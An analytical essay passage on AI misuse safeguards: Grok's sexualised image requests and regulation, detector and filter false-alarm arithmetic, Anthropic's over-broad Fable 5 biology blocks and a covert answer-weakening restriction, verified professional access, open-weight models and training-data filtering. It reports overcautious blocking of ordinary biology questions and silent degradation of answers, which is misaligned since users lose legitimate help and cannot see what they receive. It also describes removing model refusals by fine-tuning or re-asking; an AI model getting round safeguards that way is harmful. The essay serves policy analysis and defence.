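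CCDH's 65% and the 3% from Fontana and colleagues can't be compared to measure a fall, because CCDH counted any sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people that Grok fulfilled. They also had no sample from before the restrictions, and their data leave out private use and images that had disappeared by the time of the analysis.

Of the requests confirmed to have succeeded, 60.4% were for more revealing clothing, 54.1% were for a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit, and only 5.2% involved swimwear. This is consistent with a safeguard that blocked swimwear, which had made headlines, but missed its substitutes, though the researchers lacked the earlier data needed to test this. In some conversations, the user supplied one picture of the target and another of a costume, so a text-only filter would have found little to block.

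The restrictions therefore reduced the number of images within days, although they left obvious gaps. Regulators have taken much longer. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that the regulator narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet issued even a provisional finding. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom cannot investigate the separate Grok service for generating illegal images because the law does not cover that.

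The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that EU law already required X to assess Grok's risks before the scandal. X's three annual risk reports did not mention Grok, and in one X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the same week as Vergnolle's article. She doubts that new provisions are better than enforcing the old ones. Minnesota has also passed a ban. xAI sued to block it in July, and Techdirt considers it far too broad to be constitutional. Both bans target generation, where X's own changes had the quickest effect.

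### How much a late removal averts

The value of removal depends on how many people would still have seen the picture. Suppose that half of the remaining views arrive in every period of length h. A platform that removes the picture after time t then prevents this share of its eventual views:

share prevented = 2^(−t/h)

| Time in which half the remaining views arrive | Removal after 1 hour | After 48 hours | After 96 hours |
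|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 89% | 0.4% | Almost none |
| 1 day | 97% | 25% | 6% |
| 1 week | 99.6% | 82% | 67% |

The last column matters because the legal deadline starts when the victim requests removal. If she takes two days to find the picture and the platform uses its full 48 hours, the picture stays up for 96. Fontana and colleagues did not measure viewing or resharing, so their study doesn't show which row best describes X. But on any fast-moving feed, a platform can meet the deadline and still prevent very little of the early viewing.

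Removal helps more when people find content gradually than when it spreads quickly. A picture on a site that appears in searches for the victim's name can draw views for years, and one future employer seeing it may hurt the victim more than a thousand strangers seeing it. Taking it down may also spare the victim from seeing it again.

### Lawsuits, arrests and deterrence

Victims have sued both xAI and the people who used Grok. Vergnolle cites claims that xAI failed to install industry-standard guardrails. In July 2026, xAI sued a user over abuse material made with Grok. Suing the company is more practical for victims because it is easy to identify and able to pay, whereas they must first trace an anonymous user.

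On X, a small number of users were responsible for much of the harm. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56.2% of all cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3%. Banning those nine accounts early could have prevented up to a fifth of the cases, if their owners had not come back under other names.

The same figures give reason to doubt that being identifiable deters misuse. X had by then restricted image generation through Grok's account to subscribers, so these users were presumably paying customers, and they made their requests in public. Neither the payment record nor the public setting stopped them. They may have thought that nobody would pursue them, or that pictures of people in revealing clothes were legal.

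The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. A week later, MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes, closed after losing a service provider. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for a deterrent effect from the Act on three other sites. For each deepfake section, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a mixture that matched the deepfake section's activity before the two events. They then used the mixture's later activity to estimate how active the deepfake section would have been without those events.

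Activity rose above that estimate on all three sites, by an average of 737 posts a week in one site's deepfake section, 103 in another site's AI section and 3,294 on a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum. The researchers then repeated the calculation, treating each ordinary section in turn as the affected one. The first site's deepfake section diverged more than any of the 26 others, which would happen by chance about one time in 27. The 4chan result is weaker because only nine other boards were available for comparison. Two other categories on the second site showed no significant change.

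Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mostly moved activity elsewhere. But the increase on the first site began in March, before the House vote, and better AI tools could have made deepfake posting grow faster than other pornography anyway. The data end in September 2025, eight months before the Act required platforms to remove anything, and the researchers saw no sign of removals on these sites. The study is good evidence that announcing a law does not deter people, but it did not test the effect of enforcing one.

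Enforcement is hardest against people who are abroad or anonymous. After the United States passed laws against online sex-trafficking advertisements in 2018, advertising and visits grew on sites outside US jurisdiction, according to research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite. Private firms sell help with tracing, but victims have few ways to judge their promises. In October 2026 the FTC sued one firm that served victims of sextortion, or blackmail with intimate images, accusing it of misleading them into believing it would identify the criminals (FTC, 2026). A federal court temporarily halted the firm's activities.

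Some offenders know their victims personally. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and found that 86.1% asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private people, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. Even if the poster is anonymous on the forum, the victim may be able to identify them because she may know who had the photograph. These offenders are within reach of a local court or school, so the threat of punishment is more credible for them than for a forum operator overseas.

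## What do false alarms cost on each side?

Filters and detectors both raise false alarms. Because nearly everything people upload or ask for is harmless, false alarms can outnumber correct ones even when a system rarely makes mistakes. A school or court that punishes someone over a deepfake therefore relies on evidence that can be wrong.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform runs a detector for harmful deepfakes on 10 million images, 0.1% of which are harmful. The detector catches 90% of the harmful images and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Suppose also that an AI provider filters 10 million requests, 100 of which are harmful. The filter blocks 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative, although Anthropic's newest classifiers also flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

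| | Detector | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 10,000,000 images | 10,000,000 requests |
| Harmful items | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 95 |
| False flags | 99,900 | About 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 2% |

If π is the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The ratio of correct flags to false ones is easier to work with:

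correct flags / false flags = π/(1 − π) × t/f

The detector's ratio of correct to false flags is 1/999 × 90, or about 11 false flags for each correct one. The filter's ratio is 1/99,999 × 1,900, or about 53 false flags for each correct one. A smaller share of the filter's flags are right because harmful requests are 100 times as rare as harmful images in this example, while the filter's ratio of t to f is only 21 times as high as the detector's.

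Catching all 10,000 harmful images would hardly help the platform, because the 99,900 false flags would remain and only 9% of flags would be right. Lowering the false positive rate would help much more. Half the flags would be right at a rate of about 0.09%, and nine in ten at 0.01%. Such low rates are hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of real pictures, a tester needs to run it on about 3,000 real pictures without a single false flag. The comparison of commercial tools by Deshmukh and colleagues included 21 real pictures.

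A detector with high advertised accuracy can still have this problem. According to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, the detection company ScamAI claims 95.3% accuracy on its website. If that figure applied equally to harmful and harmless images, only 2% of the flags on the imaginary platform would be correct.

The example also overstates how well passive detectors find misuse, because they test for AI origin instead of harm. If another 5% of the images were harmless AI pictures, such as birthday cards, a detector that flagged 90% of those too would add 450,000 useless flags. Fewer than 2% of all its flags would then be for harmful images.

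A detector's flags are far more reliable when someone has already narrowed down what to check. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the British charity fact-checks. The table keeps the detector's error rates the same and changes only the base rate.

| Share of images that are harmful | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
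| 0.1% | 8% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 25% | 97% |

The last row is too optimistic for fact-checkers, because disputed files are harder to judge than ordinary ones. On difficult pictures chosen by Deshmukh and colleagues, the commercial tool Reality Defender caught 83.5% of the fakes and flagged 9.5% of the real ones. If a quarter of the files were fake, about 75% of its flags would be right at those rates.

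A platform can also reduce the number of flagged images by checking them with a second detector. If that detector had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 8,100 correct flags and 999 false ones would remain, so 89% would be correct. In practice, two detectors often make mistakes on the same compressed or blurred photographs, so the improvement is smaller.

### What follows from a wrong flag

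The filter makes about 53 false blocks for each correct one, so it is worth running if preventing one harmful answer matters more than losing 53 harmless ones. This is plainly true when the harmful answer would help someone with a biological weapon. The loss is also small for most users. At a rate of 0.05%, someone who makes 1,000 harmless requests a year can expect one false block every two years. If the system tells them about the block, they can rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

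The detector makes only 11 false flags for each correct one, but a false flag can do far more damage. If the platform only sends flagged pictures to a reviewer, an innocent user may never notice, though reviewing all 108,900 at one minute each would take more than 1,800 hours. If the platform automatically closes accounts or alerts the police, it will mostly be acting against innocent people. A falsely accused person may lose a job or a university place, and may have no way to prove that a picture or an essay is genuine.

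A filter can do the same damage if the provider treats a block as proof of guilt. If a provider used the filter's flags alone to decide on the bans and FBI reports that Redwood Research proposed, about 98% of them would be wrongful. Redwood's plan therefore needs experts to read the exchanges first.

### The biology filters on Fable 5

Anthropic knowingly accepted a very high rate of false alarms when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Its classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two reasons. First, its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone building a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. Second, waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, even for people who never ask about biology.

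Blocking only dangerous biology requests is difficult because beneficial and dangerous biology overlap. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore blocks dual-use requests as well as clearly harmful ones. It also blocks a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign, as it does in cybersecurity. At launch, this margin covered nearly all of biology.

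Some of the blocked questions had no plausible connection to weapons. Silicon Canals, an online publication, reports that journalists at The Verge and Business Insider found that questions about mRNA vaccines, basic cancer mechanisms and even "What are mitochondria" were sent to the weaker model. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, found that the classifier fired almost as soon as a new coding session began. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

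When a false alarm sends a question about mitochondria to a weaker model, the user loses very little, since that model can answer it well. The switches caused more trouble for independent testers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had just graded.

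A false alarm does more harm if the user cannot see it. A researcher who sees a block can go elsewhere, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may blame his own idea or build further work on a mistake. Fable 5 also had a restriction that deliberately weakened answers to requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, a smaller share than the filter in the example above blocks. The restriction still caused a much stronger protest than the biology filters did in Goldman's account. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

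On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Users should now get Fable 5's own answers about symptoms, lab results and biology lessons, and health professionals should get more help with clinical work.

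The 85% figure covers all blocked biology requests, including harmful ones, so it does not give a false positive rate for either version. It also does not show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Anthropic says only that it verified the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. If misses did not rise much, most of the blocks at launch did little for safety, and their main benefit was an earlier release.

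The remaining blocks affect fewer people, but each of them more severely. After the update, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use Fable 5 for their work. Average scores show little of this effect on the blocked subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model that only vetted organisations can use. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards lowered the average by less than one percentage point. For protein design, Anthropic gives only the Mythos 5.2 score.

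### Verified access for professionals

Better classifiers cannot remove all of these errors, because two people can send the same words for different purposes. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher may need the answer, but so may someone who wants to modify a virus to avoid the immune system and has split that task into innocent-looking questions. A filter that checks only the question must either refuse both people or answer both. Considering the user's stated purpose doesn't solve the problem, since anyone can claim to work in a hospital laboratory.

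Wybitul proposes that providers check credentials, which are harder to fake. A classifier would sort each answer into a risk category, and the system would deliver it only to users with the verification that category requires. Everyday questions would require none. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, the user would need an email address at a recognised institution and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone. In borderline cases, it would answer and keep a record for later review, replacing some prevention with monitoring.

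Verifying professional users can reduce false blocks without making the classifier more accurate. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 requests wrongly blocked in the example came from professionals, and none of the harmful requests did. If the provider verified these people and let their requests through, about 1,000 false blocks and the 95 correct ones would remain. The share of blocks that were correct would rise from 2% to 9%.

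Anthropic now runs programmes of this kind for two professions. Its Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals do advanced work with fewer interruptions, and in October 2026 Anthropic replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers. Access took longer in biology. In August Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models, while it worked with the US government on access to the stronger Mythos models and enrolled the first participants. By late November vetted life scientists could use Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

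Providers still have to monitor verified customers, because credentials show where someone works but not what they intend. The covert platform that Anthropic shut out in May served dozens of life-science researchers, many of whom could presumably have confirmed a real affiliation. Someone could also steal and use a verified customer's access key.

Verification also leaves false alarms among people who have a good reason to ask but no suitable employer, such as independent security researchers or students with nobody to vouch for them. Anthropic's cyber programme excludes users of its free plan, and its discounted plan for scientists requires a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution. Wybitul acknowledges the unequal access and the loss of privacy, but does not specify exactly what proof each category should require. A company that demands documents may lose customers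 to one that does not, and Wybitul suggests that the industry may need outside coordination before it adopts such checks.

### Real photographs that a tool calls AI-made

A person whose request a filter wrongly blocks is usually the first to know, but a photographer whose picture a detector wrongly flags may learn of it from an accuser. Full Fact (2026) found in October that Google's SynthID detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted them denied this. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

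Full Fact sensibly calls the images "apparently real", since politicians have an interest in denying that they posted AI images. A photograph of a real event could also carry a genuine watermark if someone had retouched it with Google's AI tools. The phrase "made or edited" would then be accurate, but a reader might take it to mean that the event never happened. The five images also can't establish an error rate without a count of the real photographs that the tool classified correctly. But even one wrong result can harm a politician, because an opponent can cite Google's own tool as proof of deception.

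A watermark detector should almost never raise a false alarm by chance, but its calculated error rate does not cover the software that reports the result. In July 2026, *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) described a fault in the watermark check built into Google's Gemini chatbot. Schenk, a co-founder of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, had Gemini generate a picture and a video of a robot, and took a real photograph and video of a fact-checker. In four separate chats, Schenk uploaded one real file and one generated file and asked Gemini about each in turn.

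Gemini gave the same answer for the second file as for the first every time. When the robot image came first, Gemini reported a watermark in the real photograph too. Other staff at Lead Stories reproduced the error with different files. Google told the site on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this. Until then, anyone who checked a marked image and then a real one in the same chat could expect a false alarm, however accurate the underlying detector was.

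Passive detectors have no calculated error rate, and they produce more false alarms on some kinds of images than others. Rawad Baroud, the chief executive of the detection company ZeroGPT, told NewsGuard in May 2026 that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can cause detectors to mistake real images for AI, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. A detector that flags 1% of real photographs overall could therefore flag a much larger share of war photographs, and a false alarm there may discredit evidence of a crime.

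### Accusations over text

When a detector flags text, the person accused is often a student. OpenAI's 2023 classifier, since withdrawn, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. In a course with 200 essays, 40 of them AI-written, it would have flagged about 10 of the AI essays and 14 honest ones, so a teacher who acted on every flag would have accused more innocent students than guilty ones.

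Even a much better detector would falsely flag many students over time. At a false positive rate of 1%, a student who wrote 40 honest essays during a degree would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent. Garland's analysis of differences between writers suggests they are not. A detector may repeatedly flag a student whose natural style resembles AI writing, and never flag most of the others. A teacher could easily mistake the repeated flags for corroboration, although they all have the same cause.

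Watermarks make chance errors rarer, but they can lead to a different kind of false accusation. In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick worries that people hostile to AI will use watermarks to accuse others of cheating, because a watermark shows only whether AI was used, not how. A student who has Claude translate her own essay could be accused of cheating, even though the thinking was hers.

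Masnick describes a possible harm more than a measured one. The limits on who can run Anthropic's text check should keep most amateur accusers from using it, but schools can apply for access, and a school's accusation can do a student more damage than a stranger's.

### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Deepfakes also let people caught on video, such as a politician behaving badly, claim that AI made the footage. This advantage is known as the liar's dividend. Masnick considers these denials the most notable effect of deepfakes so far, but says they usually fail. He concludes that the fear of deepfakes was largely overblown. That may be fair for political deception, but it leaves out sexual deepfakes, which do harm whether or not anyone believes them.

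Unreliable detectors make it easier for a politician to dismiss a real video as fake. Suppose five free detectors each wrongly flag 10% of real videos after a platform has compressed them. If their errors were independent, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them flags a given real video. The politician could then cite that result and ignore any detectors that didn't flag the video.

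A tool can also label a fake as authentic. Gemini did this in the second of three tests that The Intercept ran on a doctored White House photograph, although the White House did not dispute the alteration. Because detectors make errors in both directions, their results are weak evidence about any single disputed file.

Stronger evidence usually comes from outside the file, such as the original recording, footage from a second camera or a witness. A signed origin record from the camera can help too, though the lack of one should not count against a photograph.

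## What remains when a model runs on the user's own computer?

Safety classifiers, usage records and account bans all depend on a company that receives each request before the model does. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, no company receives their requests. They can use the model without a classifier, and no provider has a record of their requests or an account to ban.

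Trained refusals are part of the parameters a user downloads, but he can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on his own examples. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning restored suppressed abilities at negligible cost. Often fine-tuning is unnecessary. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes hacking tests in which the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

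The user can avoid text watermarks by running the model with other software. Nobody, including the developer, can recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 for everyone in June.

Passive detection, removal, punishment and protection of the target all remain possible. A bank can freeze a transfer, and a chemical supplier can refuse an order, whatever model was used to help plan the crime. Tracing the culprit becomes harder because no provider has records linking a picture to a person. A customised model or its pictures sometimes contain file names or captions that help investigators, but the maker can delete these.

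The largest open models need more powerful hardware than most people own, so many users rent access to them from a hosting company, which could filter requests and keep records. As of August 2025, models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the best closed systems by up to a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure the lag by finding how long before an open model's release a closed model first matched its score. Epoch AI, a research group, uses an index that combines many tests, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the lag in days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks the models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and AISI's analysis cover only hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation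 (CAISI) has its own set of tests, and *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with published questions from those with private ones.

| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Length of tasks | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
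| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that the shorter figures somewhat understate how far open models trail, perhaps because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, but Barry's later figure is at the upper end of that range.

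An average can also hide the fact that open models lack a particular ability altogether. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the open model Kimi K3 tried to write attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did for 20 flaws on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

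These figures concern language models, and there does not seem to be an equivalent running measure for image, video or voice generators. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) puts open models "several months" behind commercial ones, but that estimate comes from a UK AI Security Institute report on general-purpose AI. Open video generators may hardly lag at all in their ability to deceive people. In tests by Shykula and colleagues, volunteers found some clips from the open generator LTX 2.3 much harder to spot than those from the commercial Grok Imagine.

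### What the lag buys

If closed models refused perfectly, they would keep any particular ability from misusers only for about as long as open models lag behind closed ones. Closed models always have some newer ability to protect, however.

Open models can quickly catch up with a closed model that was released with extra safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards as a precaution against it helping users with weapons. It scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's index. An open model that Alibaba released two months later scores 145.8, a difference well within the margin of error. Kimi K2.6, released with open weights in April 2026, scores 151.6, and its lead over Opus 4 is as large as GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.

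The index measures general ability, not knowledge of weapons, so it does not prove that Kimi K2.6 could help anyone build one. But if Opus 4 was capable enough to justify the precaution, open models have probably been capable enough for months. CAISI (2026) found that one of them, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did, and noted that anyone who hosts an open model can get around its safeguards.

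The value of a delay depends on how defenders use it. AISI describes the lag in hacking as time for defenders to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers have an unguarded model of similar ability. Software makers then have to deliver the fixes quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

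Open models can already make sexual deepfakes and scam messages, and a newer closed model adds little that a blackmailer needs.

### Which tools misusers choose

The best evidence on which tools misusers choose concerns images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate it. Its analysts have seen members of dark-web forums advise each other against cloud services such as Grok Imagine, because the companies running them could keep records and trace users. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use such services.

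These offenders also share LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an image generator to a new subject. A few dozen pictures of a child are enough to train one in minutes on an ordinary computer. In December 2025, analysts counted 202 customised models on one forum, some of which reproduced the likeness of known abuse victims. The files work offline, so removing one from a website does not affect the copies people already have.

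The charity assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The true numbers are higher, because the charity cannot see what people keep on their own devices or send through encrypted networks. Its account of tools comes from forums whose members care a great deal about anonymity, and other misusers may not be as careful.

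Many people who misuse AI use whatever is easiest. The people who asked Grok to undress women in January did so in public, under their own accounts. The romance scammers whom OpenAI caught were using ChatGPT, although open models that refuse almost no requests for help with fraud were available. These cases can't show what share of misusers prefer closed models, because a provider sees only its own customers.

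Most teenagers who make sexual pictures of classmates seem to belong to this group. In a Spanish case from 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of "nudify" apps, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or spreading the pictures. In South Korea's deepfake crisis of 2024, more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

Unlike a model on the user's own computer, a nudify service has an operator who receives every photograph, even if the service runs an open-weight model behind its website. The operator could refuse the photograph, keep a record or close the account, but does none of this because it earns money from the pictures. A government can therefore fine or ban the business without having to find each user. The UK has moved to ban nudification tools, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Its government also proposed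 making it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images. That offence would cover models on private computers, though police would still have to find those computers.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer cannot stop people from altering an open model, but it can try to keep the model from learning the information they want from it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models from scratch on data with and without texts related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

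The filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of technical terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training. The strictest version removed every flagged document. A milder version ran a classifier on the flagged documents in the final stage of training and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that a model could answer by such tricks. They also had the models rate each answer separately. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

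The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after initial training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

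Filtered models still answered well when the researchers gave them a text containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Filtering also seems to do little against tendencies such as writing abuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove the small share of documents that teach precise facts, but that a model can pick up a tendency from almost any part of its training data.

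They also doubted that the protection would last, since someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can usually run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for one such attack costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expected that getting the right training text would be the greater obstacle. The research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

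That obstacle is missing for protein sequences, which are largely available in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from such sequences. The filtered models became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, though most of the loss was in retroviruses and there was almost none in the influenza family. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance and cost at most about $80, even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters.

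Other work from 2026 found ways to make filtering stronger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured the effect as

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

where the two quantities are the computation that a filtered and an unfiltered model need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token filtering and about 30 with document filtering. It grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because dangerous models are much larger than this one.

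Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained a model to predict medical text badly while it was learning everything else. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. If text is the scarce resource, this may matter more than the extra computation. The attacker also needs some skill, but AI is making that easier to replace. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that coding agents can help people remove such safeguards from open biological models.

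Filtering training data is much better suited to preventing weapons misuse than sexual deepfakes. Bengio and colleagues report that it works better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. An image generator that has learned what children look like and what sex looks like can combine the two, so the developer would have to remove one subject from the training data entirely. Even then, an add-on file trained on a few dozen pictures could restore some of what was removed.

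### Whether refusals by closed models still matter

One side of the dispute concludes that refusals by closed models achieve little and mainly inconvenience honest users, because the most committed offenders already work offline and everyone else can do so within months. Open models can also be cheap. A long simulated attack that cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI.

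The other side replies that most misusers are neither committed nor skilled. The number of Grok images fell after X restricted the tool in January, although anyone could have downloaded an open image generator instead. Some users may have done so or gone to a nudify site, and nobody appears to have tracked whether they did. But switching to another tool takes effort, and it seems unlikely that everyone who typed a one-line request under a stranger's photograph did so.

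I find the first argument more convincing for organised abuse of children, and the second for impulsive misuse. For weapons and hacking, the answer depends more on whether any open model is capable enough yet.

People also disagree about whether developers should release such models at all. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders more, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls his argument overstated, because hospitals cannot change their methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly do not cover open models, even though these cannot be withdrawn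 once released.

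## How should effort be divided between the two?

Researchers disagree about how companies, platforms and governments should divide their limited money and staff between stopping harmful outputs and dealing with them afterwards, partly because the researchers have different kinds of misuse in mind.

### The case for defending outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that defences against misuse belong primarily outside AI models, at the places where people use the outputs to do harm. They reason that a model lacks the context to recognise misuse. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, as many honest office emails do. It is malicious because of the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. Making a model refuse to write phishing emails would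 therefore require making it refuse to write emails at all. An email scanner can check the link, and companies have been improving such scanners for two decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about disinformation. Someone can ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context themselves. They cite research in which true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

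They also expect more from usage monitoring than from refusals. An investigator can judge an account by hundreds of requests instead of one, and can treat an actual attack as evidence of what the user intended. They acknowledge that defending later burdens everyone else. For instance, people have to find new ways of judging what is authentic because any video could now be AI-made.

Later evidence supports the essay's phishing example. Sun and colleagues found in 2026 that most of the phone-operating agents they tested on a real phone almost never refused fraud at the first step, partly because a fraudulent instruction often looks like an ordinary one. The biological weapons example has less support now. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that information on creating pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing the pathogen and spreading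 it. Those steps are still hard, but by June 2026 Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a weapon-maker abilities not available elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model can refuse to generate it without any context. They first listed intimate images of adults as another exception, then withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented. They still think refusing to make any nudes is a reasonable choice for a developer, because it burdens honest users far less than refusing to write emails would.

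Their argument is more about where safeguards sit than when they act. A safety classifier and an identity check are both outside the model, yet both act before the user receives anything. So someone can agree that models lack context and still fund prevention that supplies it, such as verified access for biologists. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, accepts many of its points but rejects any blanket rule about where to intervene.

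### Prevention as a way of buying time

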